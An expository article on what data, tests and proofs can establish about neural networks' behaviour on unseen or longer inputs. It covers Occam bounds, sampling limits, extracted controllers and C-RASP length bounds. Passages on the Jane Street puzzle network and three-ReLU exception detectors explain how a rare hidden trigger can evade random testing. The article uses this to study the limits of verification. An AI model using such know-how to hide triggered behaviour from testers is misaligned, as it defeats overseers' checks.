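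The bound requires fixing the programming language before drawing the data. The language must also be prefix-free, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. If fair coin flips determine the bits of a string, the string starts with a given *K*-bit program with probability $2^{-K}$. Since the string can start with at most one program, the probabilities of all programs add up to at most 1.

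Now give each program an error limit that depends on its length $K$, the number of examples $m$ and a small probability $\delta$:

$$\varepsilon_K = \frac{K \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

If a program's true error rate is above its limit, the probability that it fits all the examples is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon_K)^m \;\leq\; e^{-\varepsilon_K m} \;=\; 2^{-K}\,\delta$$

Adding this up over all programs gives at most $\delta$. So, with confidence $1-\delta$, every program that fits the data has an error rate no higher than its own limit.

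For the 60-bit rule, 1,000 examples and 99% confidence, the limit is (41.6 + 4.6)/1,000, or 4.6%. For the 21,000-bit lookup table, it is over 1,400%, which is no limit at all. The hashed table of 1,010 bits gets 70% even before one counts the code for the hash, and coin flips would do better than that. (The 1,000 inputs in the example are all different, so they aren't strictly independent, but the bound still holds because repeats would only waste draws.)

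If the language didn't have to be fixed first, someone could give the lookup table a one-bit name and get an error limit of 0.5%, even though the table is wrong on half of the inputs it hasn't stored.

An error rate of 4.6% allows about 48,000 wrong inputs. Lowering the bound to less than one wrong input would take 48 million examples, 46 times the number of inputs in the domain. The bound is therefore most useful when the domain is far too large to check in full and a small error rate is acceptable.

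The bound also applies only to the program. Suppose the network has memorized the 1,000 examples and returns 0 for everything else. It is wrong on about half of all new inputs, but the bound is still 4.6%, because the calculation doesn't involve the network. Treating the network itself as a program doesn't help, because at 45,000 bits it is too long for the bound to limit its error.

The bound carries over in one case, when the network computes the same function as some program of at most 60 bits. The network's error rate is then also at most 4.6%, even if nobody knows which program it is, because the bound holds for all programs at once. The program needn't be the shortest one that computes the function, and at 300 bits the limit would still be 21%. But we lack a reason to believe that the trained network computes such a function.

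### Testing the network against the program

A more direct approach is to run the network and the program on fresh inputs and compare their answers. If they disagree on a share $p$ of the domain, the probability of seeing no disagreement in $n$ random tests is $(1-p)^n$. For 10,000 tests, this falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds 0.03%. So if none of the tests finds a disagreement, one can be 95% confident that the two disagree on at most 0.03% of inputs. In the running example, they could still disagree on about 314 inputs.

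The training inputs don't count as tests, because training adjusted the network until it gave the right answers on them. If someone uses the same inputs to choose the program and to test it, the limit on the disagreement rate needs a correction. For example, trying 1,000 candidate programs on the same 10,000 inputs and keeping one that never disagreed with the network raises the limit from 0.03% to 0.1%. Somani avoided this problem by drawing new prompts after choosing each circuit.

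The number of tests needed for a given limit doesn't depend on the size of the domain, so sampling remains possible when no other method is. For strings of up to 150 symbols from a two-symbol alphabet, 10,000 tests with no disagreement again give an upper limit of 0.03% on the disagreement rate. In a domain this large, that limit still allows disagreement on about $10^{42}$ strings.

The limit also holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. In a uniform sample, one input in 1,024 is a tie. Suppose users of the comparison network enter a tie one time in four, so that each tie comes up 256 times as often as in the tests. If all 314 possible disagreements are ties, the network and the program disagree on 31% of ties, and so on 7.7% of the inputs users enter. In general, if no input is more than *c* times as likely in use as in testing, the limit rises by at most a factor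 of *c*. No value of *c* covers an input that could never have come up in testing, so the tests give no limit for it.

Someone who suspects a particular kind of input can test it separately. Only 3,070 pairs have *a* and *b* differing by at most 1, so one can run them all and test the rest at random. This is certain to find any mistake on ties, but it depends on guessing where the mistakes might be.

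### One exception in a million inputs

The program "1 if *a* exceeds *b*, else 0, but the other way round for *a* = 700 and *b* = 31" differs from the plain rule on one input. Naming that input takes 20 bits, so the program has about 80 bits instead of 60. It fits the training data unless the exception is among the 1,000 examples, which has a probability of 0.1%. The Occam bound limits its error to 6.0%, hardly worse than the plain rule's 4.6%. Each of the million or so inputs gives one such program, and all but 1,000 of them fit the data. A further 10,000 random tests would have about a 1% chance of finding a given exception.

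A network can hold an exception just as easily. Let the input weights turn the 20 bits into a single whole number $z$, and let $t$ be the number for the exceptional input. Three ReLU units, written here as $R$, are enough to detect it:

$$R(z-t+1) - 2R(z-t) + R(z-t-1)$$

This expression is 1 when $z = t$ and 0 for every other whole number. For example, if $z$ is three more than $t$, the terms are 4, −6 and 2, which sum to 0. Adding or subtracting a multiple of the expression in the output layer reverses one answer out of 1,048,576 and leaves the rest unchanged.

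The only reasons against an exception are that it makes the program longer and that the data don't require it. But even an ideal preference for short programs wouldn't exclude exceptions. Suppose a learner picks among the programs that fit, with probability proportional to $2^{-K}$. Each program with one exception is then about a million times less likely than the plain rule, but about a million of them fit, so together they are about as likely as the plain rule. Each further bit needed to express an exception halves their total probability, so if an exception takes 25 extra bits instead of about 20, they are together about a thirtieth as likely as the plain rule. A learner that always takes the shortest program that fits would do better, because it would never add an exception that the data didn't require.

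### The shortest network that fits

In *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, Chatterjee and Sudijono prove that a learner of this second kind generalizes if it searches over networks. They describe a network by writing out its weights and constants, layer by layer, in an alphabet that includes a symbol for "repeat this block *k* times". A network's description length is the length of the shortest such text.

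The programs use whole-number variables, loops, simple conditions, addition and comparison. Suppose a program has *L* statements and *V* variables, and no variable ever exceeds *B*. The construction turns each loop into one block of layers repeated *B* + 1 times, which takes hardly more text to describe than a single copy. The network's description length is therefore at most a constant times $L^3V^2 \log B$.

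Now suppose such a program produces the labels, and someone finds the shortest network that fits all $n$ examples. With probability $1-\delta$, its error rate on new inputs from the same distribution is at most $\varepsilon$, provided that

$$n \;\geq\; \frac{c\,L^3V^2 \ln B + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

where $c$ is a fixed constant. The proof resembles that of the Occam bound. Let $s$ be the limit on the description length of the network built from the program. The number of networks with descriptions of at most $s$ symbols grows exponentially with $s$, but it is finite. If two of these networks differ on a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs or more, they agree on all $n$ examples with a probability of at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With enough examples, it becomes unlikely that any such pair agrees on all of them. The network built from the program fits the data, so the shortest network that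 fits can't be longer than $s$. Both are in the collection and both agree with all the labels, so they almost certainly differ on less than $\varepsilon$ of inputs.

Chatterjee and Sudijono's main example is a program that recognizes prime numbers up to $N$. It multiplies every pair of numbers from 2 to its input and checks whether any product equals the input. The full program has 11 statements and 9 variables, and no value exceeds $N^2$. The average error rate of the shortest network that fits $n$ examples is then at most a constant times $\ln N / n$.

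A low error rate isn't impressive by itself here, because primes are rare. Fewer than 8% of numbers up to a million are prime, so a network that always outputs "not prime" has an error rate below 8%. The share of primes up to $N$ shrinks roughly as $1/\ln N$, so to beat that error rate, the number of examples must be much larger than $(\ln N)^2$, which is only about 190 when $N$ is a million.

However, the factor $L^3V^2$ is 107,811 for this program. Even if $c$ were 1, the formula would require about three million examples to give any limit below 100%, and there are only a million numbers to test. Judging by the steps of the proof, $c is probably larger than 1. The theorem becomes useful for much larger numbers, because the number of examples required grows only with the logarithm of *N*. With $c$ at 1, about 11 billion examples would be enough to do better than always answering "not prime"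 on numbers of up to 100 digits.

The network in the proof is also very different from the networks people train. The program has three nested loops, counting the one that does the multiplication. For primes up to a million, each loop becomes a block repeated about $10^{12}$ times, so the network has more than $10^{36}$ layers. It has a short description, but no computer could run it. Chatterjee and Sudijono know of no general way to find the shortest network except brute force, and they point out that their theorem doesn't cover networks trained by gradient methods.

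The shortest network that fits the examples may also behave differently from the original program. If all the examples happened to be composite numbers, it would return 0 for every input, including primes. Wrong labels lengthen the network's description, because it has to store each one as an exception in order to fit it. Chatterjee and Sudijono prove that if a small share of the labels is wrong, the limit on the error rate levels off at a multiple of that share as the data grows, instead of falling to zero.

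### Does training find short programs?

According to the program-synthesis hypothesis, deep learning works because training is in effect a practical search for short programs built from simple parts. The idea goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who in the 1960s described an ideal learner that considers every program and counts shorter ones more heavily. No computer can carry out this procedure, and even approximations take exponential time. If the hypothesis is right, training reaches similar results by making small adjustments to the network's weights.

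The best evidence that training can favour a compact rule over stored answers comes from networks that researchers have taken apart. Nanda and colleagues found the clock algorithm in a small transformer trained on 30% of the sums modulo 113. The network soon fitted all of these sums but did no better than chance on the rest. Much later, over a few thousand training steps, it began to get the rest right, and the circular arrangement of the numbers appeared in its weights around the same time. Storing the roughly 3,800 training answers takes about 26,000 bits, while the rule needs perhaps a few dozen. Both fit the training data perfectly, so something other than the fit favoured the rule.

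In this case, weight decay was the cause, so the example is less general than it looks. The network was tiny, the weight decay was strong, and Musat's theorem connects small weights to short programs only at the global optimum of training.

Such clear results are rare, and most large networks look messy inside. Supporters of the hypothesis reply that researchers may be looking at the wrong level. Someone who studied a games console one transistor at a time wouldn't find the game's code either, although the code is there. This is a fair point about the limits of current methods, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a failed search for a program would not count against it.

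Experiments on simplicity bias, such as those of Mingard and colleagues with seven-bit inputs, test the idea without examining the networks' internals. Chatterjee and Sudijono cite several studies in which perceptrons and transformers with random weights tended to compute simple functions, and others with similar findings for trained networks. They suggest that proving that gradient methods typically find low-complexity networks could lead to practical guarantees, but nobody has proved this yet.

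Even if the bias is real, these experiments can't show that the comparison network follows a short rule without exceptions, because a network with a single exception would give the same results.

### Simplicity that isn't length

A more basic objection is that training may favour a kind of simplicity other than program length. *Simple versus Short*, an essay on singular learning theory, makes this argument about Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability distribution over all settings of the weights and shifts probability towards the settings that predict the data well. It therefore favours functions that a large volume of settings computes, at least approximately.

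In simple statistical models, this volume is larger for functions that need fewer parameters. Neural networks don't follow this rule. The essay illustrates the difference with programs run on a machine that has a small probability of misreading each symbol. Only some programs can recover from a misread symbol.

Suppose a program fails whenever the machine misreads a certain symbol, which happens with probability *q*. Another program runs the same step three times and takes a majority vote, so it fails only if at least two of the three readings are wrong. To keep failures below 1%, *q* must be below 1% for the first program but can be almost 6% for the second. The second program therefore predicts well over a wider range of settings, so the Bayesian learner gives it more weight than an equally long program without the vote. The weight partly reflects robustness, which program length doesn't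 measure.

The essay's example concerns Turing machines and its argument concerns Bayesian learning. How either relates to ordinary training is not well understood. One possible sign of the same preference in real networks is that some attention heads in transformers take over the work of others that a researcher removes. Somani's large model behaved similarly, as it hardly needed the two heads in its quotation circuit.

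Goodfire's *From SLT to AIT* tries to connect the volume of weight settings to guarantees that survive a change in the inputs. Goodfire, an interpretability company, considers a Bayesian learner that predicts one label after another and updates its weights each time. Its loss is measured in bits. If it gives the right label a probability of one half, it loses one bit, and if it gives one quarter, it loses two. For any function that some setting of the weights computes,

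$$\text{learner's total loss} \;\leq\; \text{function's total loss} + \log_2\frac{V}{V_f} + n\varepsilon$$

Here $V$ is the volume of all settings, $V_f$ is the volume of those that match the function to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ on every possible input, and $n$ is the number of predictions.

Suppose one setting in $2^{60}$ computes the comparison rule on every input, with a negligible tolerance. The learner's total loss is then at most about 60 bits. Each wrong answer adds at least one bit to the loss, so the learner makes at most about 60 mistakes, however long the sequence is. This holds for any choice of inputs, even if the first 1,000 examples contain no ties and all later ones are ties.

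The guarantee depends on the learner seeing the correct label after every prediction. A network whose weights stay fixed after training gets no correction, so it could be wrong on every tie. The 60 bits in this example come from the volume of weight settings, not the length of the rule, and Goodfire leaves open how the two are related. It thinks some architectures probably give short programs far too little volume, since the proof's definition of a network is broad enough to include polynomials. Recurrent networks and transformers that write out intermediate steps are better candidates because they can simulate a general-purpose computer with limited time and memory. However, a proof for these transformers was harder than expected.

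### A network that almost always returns 0

Random tests can do badly when an exception is rare enough, as a puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street shows. The firm published all the weights of a network that reads a short text and returns a number, and asked people to work out what the network does. It returns 0 for almost every text. *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes how a university student named Alex solved the puzzle.

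The network had about 2,500 layers of weights, all of them whole numbers, so Alex could see that someone had designed it by hand. The last two layers repeated the expression above for detecting a single value, once for each of 16 bytes. The network returned 1 only if all 16 bytes matched a stored value. Alex could read that value from the weights, but not the text that would produce it.

He first tried solvers. He merged units that only passed values along, which reduced the problem from about two million units to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish. He then worked out the range of values each unit could take, which let him restate the problem with 200,000 true-or-false variables. After a day, another solver had reduced these to 20,000 but made no further progress.

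Alex then considered what kind of function a puzzle designer would choose if nobody was meant to reverse it. The layer widths repeated in 32 identical blocks, which suggested a hash function. He ran texts through the network, compared the values before the last layers with several common hashes, and found that MD5 matched. The answer was two lower-case English words separated by a space. He had already tried pairs from a list of the 10,000 most common words without success, but a longer list contained the right pair.

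"Return 0" is a program of a few bits that would pass any realistic number of random tests against this network. MD5 produces 128 bits, so a random text's hash matches the stored value with a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-39}$. If each character can take 256 values, about $2^{128}$ texts of 32 characters should still make the network return 1, but nobody knows how to find them except by guessing.

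The longer program, "compute MD5 and compare the result with the stored value", makes guessing much easier. A list of 100,000 words gives ten billion pairs. An ordinary program can try them all in about an hour at three million hashes a second. Running the network's thousands of layers on each pair would take far longer.

But that program didn't match the network everywhere either, because Alex found that the network computed MD5 incorrectly for texts of more than 32 characters. Part of MD5 records the length of the text in bits, split into bytes. A text of 48 characters has 384 bits, which the bytes should represent as 128 and 1 (128 + 1 × 256), but the network put 384 in the first byte and 0 in the second. Alex spent two days trying to use this as a clue before Jane Street told him it was a mistake in the network. Even the people who had written every weight were wrong about which program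 the network computed on some inputs.

The puzzle shows that a network's weights can encode an exception that no feasible amount of random testing would find, so passing random tests is weak evidence that nobody has deliberately hidden unwanted behaviour in a network. It isn't evidence that trained networks contain such exceptions, because ordinary training would be very unlikely to produce the puzzle's network.

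### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

A less extreme problem is that a simplified version of a network can match it on familiar inputs but differ from it on a new kind. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and nesting up to ten deep. The task was to predict which bracket closes next when its partner is at least ten positions back.

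The transformers seem to solve this by computing how deeply each bracket is nested and then attending to the latest unmatched opening bracket. The second layer chooses where to attend by comparing a vector for the current position with vectors for the earlier ones. Friedman and colleagues simplified these vectors to make stand-ins for the network. In some, they kept only the few directions in which the vectors varied most across 1,000 training strings. In others, they sorted the vectors into clusters and replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster.

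Stand-ins with as few as four directions made nearly the same predictions as the network on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On new patterns, the network was still almost perfect but the stand-ins often gave different answers, so anyone relying on them would have expected the network to do worse than it did.

Another simplification, which made the stand-in put all its attention on the highest-scoring position instead of spreading it out, had the opposite effect. The stand-in matched the network well on both familiar and new patterns. But on strings nested more than ten levels deep, where the network was right only about 75% of the time, the stand-in did slightly better. It would have made the network look more reliable than it was, and the tests on new patterns would not have revealed this.

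Part of the explanation is that the simplified vectors kept coarse information and lost finer detail. For instance, they recorded whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, which is often enough to find its partner in an easy string. A stand-in with eight directions made much the same errors as the network at familiar depths, but failed on many strings at depths 11 and 12 that the network handled correctly.

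Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger transformers that predict the next character of computer code. The models were trained on Java, and simplifying a head's vectors changed their predictions more often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was small for spaces and standard keywords, and larger for closing brackets and names already used in the code. One head seemed to be an induction head, copying earlier names. With this head simplified, the model kept 75% of its correct predictions of repeated names in Java, but as few as 61% in the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

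Friedman and colleagues studied small models and simplified only one part at a time. They suggest that including unusual inputs when choosing the directions or clusters might narrow the gap, but a feature that matters on new inputs may still be too weak in the vectors for the simplification to keep.

The same risk applies to extracted programs, because the methods that produce them also drop whatever seems not to matter on the inputs at hand. If Huang and colleagues prune a line because removing it barely changes the answers on their test strings, that line may still matter on other kinds of strings. A match accuracy therefore needs a description of the inputs it was measured on, and anyone who expects different inputs has to measure it again on those.

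## Proving behaviour on inputs longer than any in the data

Nobody can test a network on inputs of every length, because there are infinitely many lengths. For some machines, though, a finite set of tests is enough to prove agreement on all inputs.

### When finite testing is enough

A finite-state transducer is a finite-state machine that outputs one symbol for every symbol it reads. If the outputs of two transducers with $n_1$ and $n_2$ states differ on some string, however long, they also differ on some string of at most $n_1 + n_2 - 1$ symbols.

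To see why, sort the states of both machines together into groups. At stage *k*, two states share a group if no string of up to *k* symbols makes them produce different outputs. At stage 0, all the states are in one group. Each later stage compares where the states lead after one symbol, using the groups from the stage before. If a stage splits no group, the next stage uses the same groups and splits none either, so the splitting has ended. There can be at most $n_1 + n_2$ groups, so the splitting ends after at most $n_1 + n_2 - 1$ stages. If the two starting states still share a group then, the machines produce the same outputs on strings of every length.

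Some pairs of machines can be told apart only by testing strings of the full length. For example, a one-state machine that always outputs 0 agrees with a five-state machine that outputs 0 for the first four symbols and 1 for the fifth on every string of up to four symbols. They first differ at the fifth symbol, and the full length for this pair is 1 + 5 − 1 = 5.

The bound also applies to the recurrent version of the comparison program, which works for numbers of any length. Its single bit *s* gives it two states, and it can output *s* after every column of bits. To check whether a five-state transducer does the same job, it is enough to run both machines on every string of 2 + 5 − 1 = 6 columns. Each column has four possible values, so there are $4^6$ = 4,096 strings. These also cover the shorter strings, because both machines output something after every column. If the outputs always match,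 the five-state machine compares numbers of any length correctly.

This works only if the tester knows a limit on the number of states. A machine with 5,000 states can output 0 for 4,999 symbols and then 1, so passing every test up to length 4,999 doesn't rule it out. A recurrent network on real hardware does have a limit, since its memory is finite, but the limit is enormous. Eight hidden units of 32 bits each have $2^{256}$ possible settings, so the bound asks for strings of about $10^{77}$ symbols. (Marzouk and de la Higuera's undecidability result concerns networks that compute with exact numbers, which have no limit at all.)

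### What examples can never settle

In 1967, Gold studied a weaker standard called identification in the limit. A learner receives examples one at a time and outputs a program after each. It succeeds if it eventually settles on a correct program, even if it never confirms that the program is correct. Chen, Ma and Li note in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) that Gold proved many classes of functions learnable in this sense.

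Finite-state machines are one such class. The learner tries machines in order of size and outputs the first that fits the examples so far. The examples eventually rule out every wrong machine that comes before the right one. If the learner is also given a limit on the number of states, the transducer bound determines when it can stop.

Gold also proved that no learner can do this for all computable functions, as Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) recall in *Differentiable Exact Learning*. Letting the learner choose the inputs doesn't help.

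A later form of the argument uses the learner to construct a function it cannot learn. The learner first sees a few examples of a function that returns 0 or 1. The function could then continue with only 0s or only 1s. The learner's current guess is wrong for at least one of these continuations, so it must eventually change its guess on that one. The construction simulates both, follows whichever makes the learner change its guess first, and repeats from there. The resulting function is computable, because anyone can calculate it by running the learner, but the learner never settles on a program for it.

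Listing programs in order of size fails here because some programs never halt and no general method can identify them, which is also a problem in the search for the shortest program.

Gold's theorem rules out a method that can learn every computable function, but it doesn't rule out one that can learn the rule for addition. It also covers only learners given just inputs and outputs. A learner that is also given the intermediate steps can check a candidate rule one step at a time.

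### Learning from the steps of a calculation

In their preprint, Papazov and colleagues train networks on such steps. The network controls a pointer on an unlimited grid of cells, nearly all blank. At each step it reads the symbol in the current cell, replaces it with a symbol, which may be the same one, and then either moves the pointer left, right, up or down, or stops. The grid holds all the numbers, so the network only has to store which part of the procedure it is carrying out. A finite-state machine can do that, and finite-state machines with an unlimited grid to write on can compute anything a computer can.

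For each task, the researchers wrote an expert controller by hand. A training trace lists what the expert read, what it wrote and how it moved at every step, but not its internal state. In earlier work, Papazov and Flammarion had proved that such traces make every computable function identifiable in the limit, but also that some controllers need impractically many or impractically long traces.

The main network design is very simple. Its memory is a list $h$ of numbers, and each symbol $x$ has three matrices of its own:

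$$h_t = A[x_t]\,h_{t-1}, \qquad \text{write scores} = B[x_t]\,h_{t-1}, \qquad \text{move scores} = C[x_t]\,h_{t-1}$$

The network takes the highest-scoring symbol and the highest-scoring move. If $h$ has a 1 in one position and 0 elsewhere, the position of the 1 can represent a state, and suitable matrices then reproduce any finite-state controller exactly. For binary addition, $h$ has 11 numbers, one for each of the expert's states, and the network has 891 parameters.

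Papazov and colleagues trained nine networks per task, varying the length of training and the learning-rate schedule. A network passed at a given length if it matched the expert at every step on ten random pairs of numbers and on every pair in which each number repeats a single digit, such as 111 and 000.

| Task | States in the expert | Training traces | Longest number in training | Longest number tested | Networks that passed at that length |
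|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 11 | 25 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Binary multiplication | 32 | 100 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 3 of 9 |
| Decimal addition | 19 | 250 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Decimal multiplication | 108 | 10,000 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 2 of 9 |

Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made only of 1s takes the expert 50,070,010 steps, and five of the networks for binary addition got every step right.

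All nine of those networks passed on the random pairs. Only the pairs with repeated digits revealed errors in the other four. Adding numbers made only of 1s sends a carry through all 5,000 digits, while the longest carry in a random sum of that size is usually about ten digits. The Neural GPU, a design from 2015, had a similar weakness. After training on 20-bit numbers, it multiplied random 2,000-bit numbers correctly, but later tests found failures on long carries and repetitive inputs.

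The most ambitious task was to run other programs. The 15-state expert reads a description of a Turing machine (a simple model of a computer) from the grid and runs that machine on an input that is also on the grid. A network with 4,335 parameters learned to do this from 75 traces of five machines on inputs of at most five symbols. It then ran those five machines and five new ones on inputs of 500 symbols and made no errors on any test input.

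Standard recurrent networks also reached the caps for binary addition and multiplication, so the results don't depend on the unusual design, but they do depend on the traces. These contain far more information than the answers alone, and someone who already knows the algorithm must write them. The experiments therefore show that training can recover a known procedure exactly enough to work on very long inputs, but not that it can discover one.

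### Wrong controllers that match every short trace

The training traces don't force this success, and Papazov and colleagues prove it by building controllers that match every short trace and then fail.

The correct controller for binary addition starts by moving right across *a* in a single state until it reaches the plus sign. The wrong controller replaces this state with four, which count the digits of *a*. It does exactly what the expert does when *a* has up to three digits, but stops if it meets a fourth. Given 1111 + 1, it stops at the fourth step and leaves the sum on the grid undone.

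There are 14 strings of one to three bits, so 196 sums are possible within the training lengths. The wrong controller, which has 14 states rather than the correct 11, produces the expert's trace on all of them, so even a complete training set would not have excluded it. For multiplication, a controller with 38 states matches the 32-state expert as long as the left number has at most five digits, and stops at the sixth.

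A preference for fewer states would favour the experts over these two rivals. To check whether the networks had simply lacked room for the wrong rules, Papazov and colleagues tested a second design, whose memory held two or three times as many numbers as the expert had states. These networks could represent the wrong rules, yet five of the six trained on each binary task passed at the full test length. Training evidently avoided these particular rules, but nobody knows why or how reliably. The researchers don't claim that the failed runs had learned the wrong rules.

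### No algorithm can say how far to test

Testing on numbers of up to four digits would have caught the wrong adder, but Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can calculate, for every pair of controllers, how long the test inputs need to be. The proof uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve this problem in general.

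For any Turing machine *N* and input *w*, we can build two controllers that each use the grid to simulate *n* steps of *N* on *w* when given an input of length *n*. They behave identically throughout the simulation, and their final actions differ if and only if *N* has halted by then. The two controllers therefore agree on every input if and only if *N* never halts on *w*.

Suppose an algorithm could take the two controllers and return a length *L* such that agreement up to *L* guarantees agreement everywhere. We could then run both on every input of up to *L* symbols, which takes finite time because every run ends. Agreement would prove that *N* never halts, and a difference would prove that it does. This would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. For any single pair, a sufficient length does exist, and someone may be able to prove what it is.

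The controllers are finite-state transducers, but this result does not contradict the bound of $n_1 + n_2 - 1$, because the bound assumes that the tester can feed the machines any string of symbols. On the grid, a controller reads whatever is in the current cell, which may be something it wrote many steps earlier. In the halting construction, the two controllers differ on a short string of symbols that includes the sign that *N* has halted. Deciding whether they ever read that string during a real run is equivalent to deciding whether *N* halts.

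Agreement on every string up to the bound would still prove two controllers equivalent, but this condition is too strict, because controllers that behave identically on every sum may respond differently to symbols that never appear in a sum.

### Extracting a machine and proving it correct

No test length is enough in general, so Papazov and colleagues extract small machines from eight of their trained networks and prove those machines correct. They start by running the network and looking for clusters in its hidden states, much like Michaud and colleagues did.

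The method puts two hidden states in the same cluster if they lie within a distance ε of each other, or if a chain of hidden states connects them with each step no longer than ε. Each cluster becomes a state of the machine. If the network reads the same symbol in two hidden states of a cluster but acts differently, the clusters are too coarse, so the method halves ε and starts again. If the network acts the same way but moves to different clusters, the method merges those clusters and checks again. It leaves instructions blank for symbols that the network never read in a given state.

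For binary addition, after merging states that behave identically, the machine extracted from 100 runs on numbers of up to ten digits had 22 states, twice as many as the expert. For example, the expert uses one state to move right across both numbers, while the extracted machine uses one state for *a* and another for *b*. Showing that the two machines do the same thing therefore requires a proof.

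That proof follows how the expert adds. The expert first puts a marker below the last digit of *a*. In each round, it erases the last remaining digit of *b*, moves it left to the marker, adds it to the digit above, and passes on any carry. It then moves the marker one column left and fetches the next digit. After *k* rounds, the number on the left equals *a* plus the value of the last *k* digits of *b*. For the binary sum 111 + 11 (7 + 3 in decimal), the left number is 1000 after one round and 1010, or 10 in decimal, after two.

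The proof divides this procedure into 27 phases, such as "carry a 1 left to the marker". For each phase, it lists the expert's state and the states the extracted machine may be in. For every symbol either machine could read in that phase, it checks that both write the same symbol, make the same move and enter states listed for the next phase. This takes only 50 checks. Both machines start in the first phase, and after every step they are in the same phase as each other, with identical grids. By induction, they behave identically at every step, however long the numbers are.

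The 50 checks are sufficient only if the list of readable symbols is complete, and proving that takes a general argument about the procedure. For instance, if *b* had *n* digits at the start, the digit being fetched is always *n* + 1 columns from the marker. The first two cells on the way back are therefore always blank, so it doesn't matter what either machine would do with another symbol there.

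OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra wrote all eight proofs, which cover binary and decimal arithmetic and the machine that runs other machines. A program checks the finite lists of steps, of which decimal multiplication has 1,509. Papazov and colleagues checked the general arguments themselves, without the full computer check that proofs in Lean receive.

The clustering method produced a controller that runs Turing machines but has no instruction for starting on a blank cell, because no sampled run had started on one. The theorem would be false for empty inputs, so it excludes them.

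### From the machine back to the network

The eight theorems are about the extracted machines. Concluding that the network itself adds correctly at every length requires assuming that it always behaves like the machine. Papazov and colleagues state two versions of this assumption.

With clustering, the researchers assume that adding any further run of the network to the data would leave the extracted machine unchanged. The proof then carries over easily, because every run of the network follows a path through the machine. But this assumes most of what the proof is meant to establish, and the researchers can only test the assumption, not prove it. For binary addition, the machine stopped changing after the first few of the 100 runs, but for decimal multiplication it was still changing at about the 1,870th of 2,000.

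A plateau like this can be misleading. Suppose one number in the hidden state drifts by a billionth each step, and the network makes a mistake once the drift reaches 0.1. It would then work perfectly for 100 million steps, twice the length of the longest addition tested.

The second design makes the risk easier to express. Its hidden state is a list of probabilities, one for each state of a machine, and each column of its matrices is also a list of probabilities. A penalty added after normal training pushes every list towards a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Reading off the largest entry in each column then gives a machine, which has 17 states for binary addition.

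For this design, the assumption is that the hidden state always stays close to a list with a single 1. Let ε be the largest total deviation at any step of any run, ρ the largest rounding error in a score, and μ the smallest lead that the right action has over any other when the hidden state is exact. A deviation of ε reduces the lead by at most ε, and rounding can change both scores, so the network always acts like the machine if

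$$\varepsilon + 2\rho < \mu$$

If the right action always scores at least 0.98 and the others at most 0.02, μ is 0.96, and the hidden state can have a large error before a wrong action scores highest.

The hard part is showing that ε stays small forever. After the extra training, each column in the arithmetic networks leaks at most about one part in eight million to the wrong places. If every step leaked that much and none of it came back, only about 0.25% would be left in the right place after the 50 million steps of the longest addition. The real networks may well do better, but the sharpness of the matrices doesn't prove it. The assumption that ε stays small therefore also has only experimental support.

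### Short RASP programs and longer inputs

The transformers in these experiments have neither an external grid nor a loop over a small state, and theorists have instead studied their behaviour on long inputs through programs. In 2023, Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a transformer length-generalizes on a task if and only if the task has a short program in RASP-L, a version of RASP. Huang and colleagues' success in decompiling length-generalizing transformers fits this conjecture.

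In 2025, Xinting Huang, Andy Yang and colleagues made the conjecture precise. One of the languages they connected it to is C-RASP, whose programs count how many positions so far meet some condition and compare sums of these counts. For example, the program "#*a* > #*b*" accepts strings with more *a*s than *b*s. Conditions can themselves contain counts, and a program's depth is how many levels of counts it nests. They proved that an idealized learner generalizes to all lengths on tasks with a C-RASP program once its training strings are long enough, but they didn't say how long the strings must be.

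Chen, Ma and Li asked whether one can calculate the length from a limit on the program's size. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen, Ma and Li found such bounds for programs of depth one and for some of depth two. They also proved that a bound is computable exactly when an algorithm can decide whether two programs are equivalent. Given a bound, one can decide equivalence by testing both programs on every string up to that length. Given an algorithm for equivalence, one can compute a bound by going through all pairs of programs within the size limit, finding the shortest string that separates each pair that differs, and taking the length of the longest of these strings.

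Yang and colleagues then proved that no algorithm can decide equivalence for C-RASP programs, even at depth two. Their proof uses the fact that no algorithm can decide in general whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. For any such equation, they construct a C-RASP program that accepts only strings whose symbol counts solve it. For $x + y = z$, the program accepts strings with as many *z*s as *x*s and *y*s together. Multiplication requires a more complicated construction. If the equation has no solution, the program is equivalent to one that rejects every string. The necessary training length therefore grows faster than any computable function of the program's size.

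This result concerns the worst-case programs and depends on counts that can grow without limit, but real transformers round their numbers. Yang and colleagues show that transformers with a fixed precision correspond to a weaker language, C-RASP₊, which can compare a count with a constant but can't subtract one count from another. Training strings of exponential length are enough for this language, and necessary for some programs. For instance, "#*a* > 1000" and "#*a* > 1001" are short programs because their constants take ten bits each, but no string of fewer than 1,001 symbols distinguishes them.

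*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) derives its bound from the network's weights instead of a program's size. For a class of two-layer transformers, it gives a training length that is sufficient for generalizing to longer inputs and grows with the size of the weights.

Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* that the learner needs only strings with a short compressed form. Using only these strings reduces the number of training strings from doubly exponential in the program's size to exponential. The string that separates the two programs above qualifies, because it can be written as "*a*, 1,001 times". Needing every string of that length would be a serious obstacle, since there are $2^{1001}$ of them over two letters.

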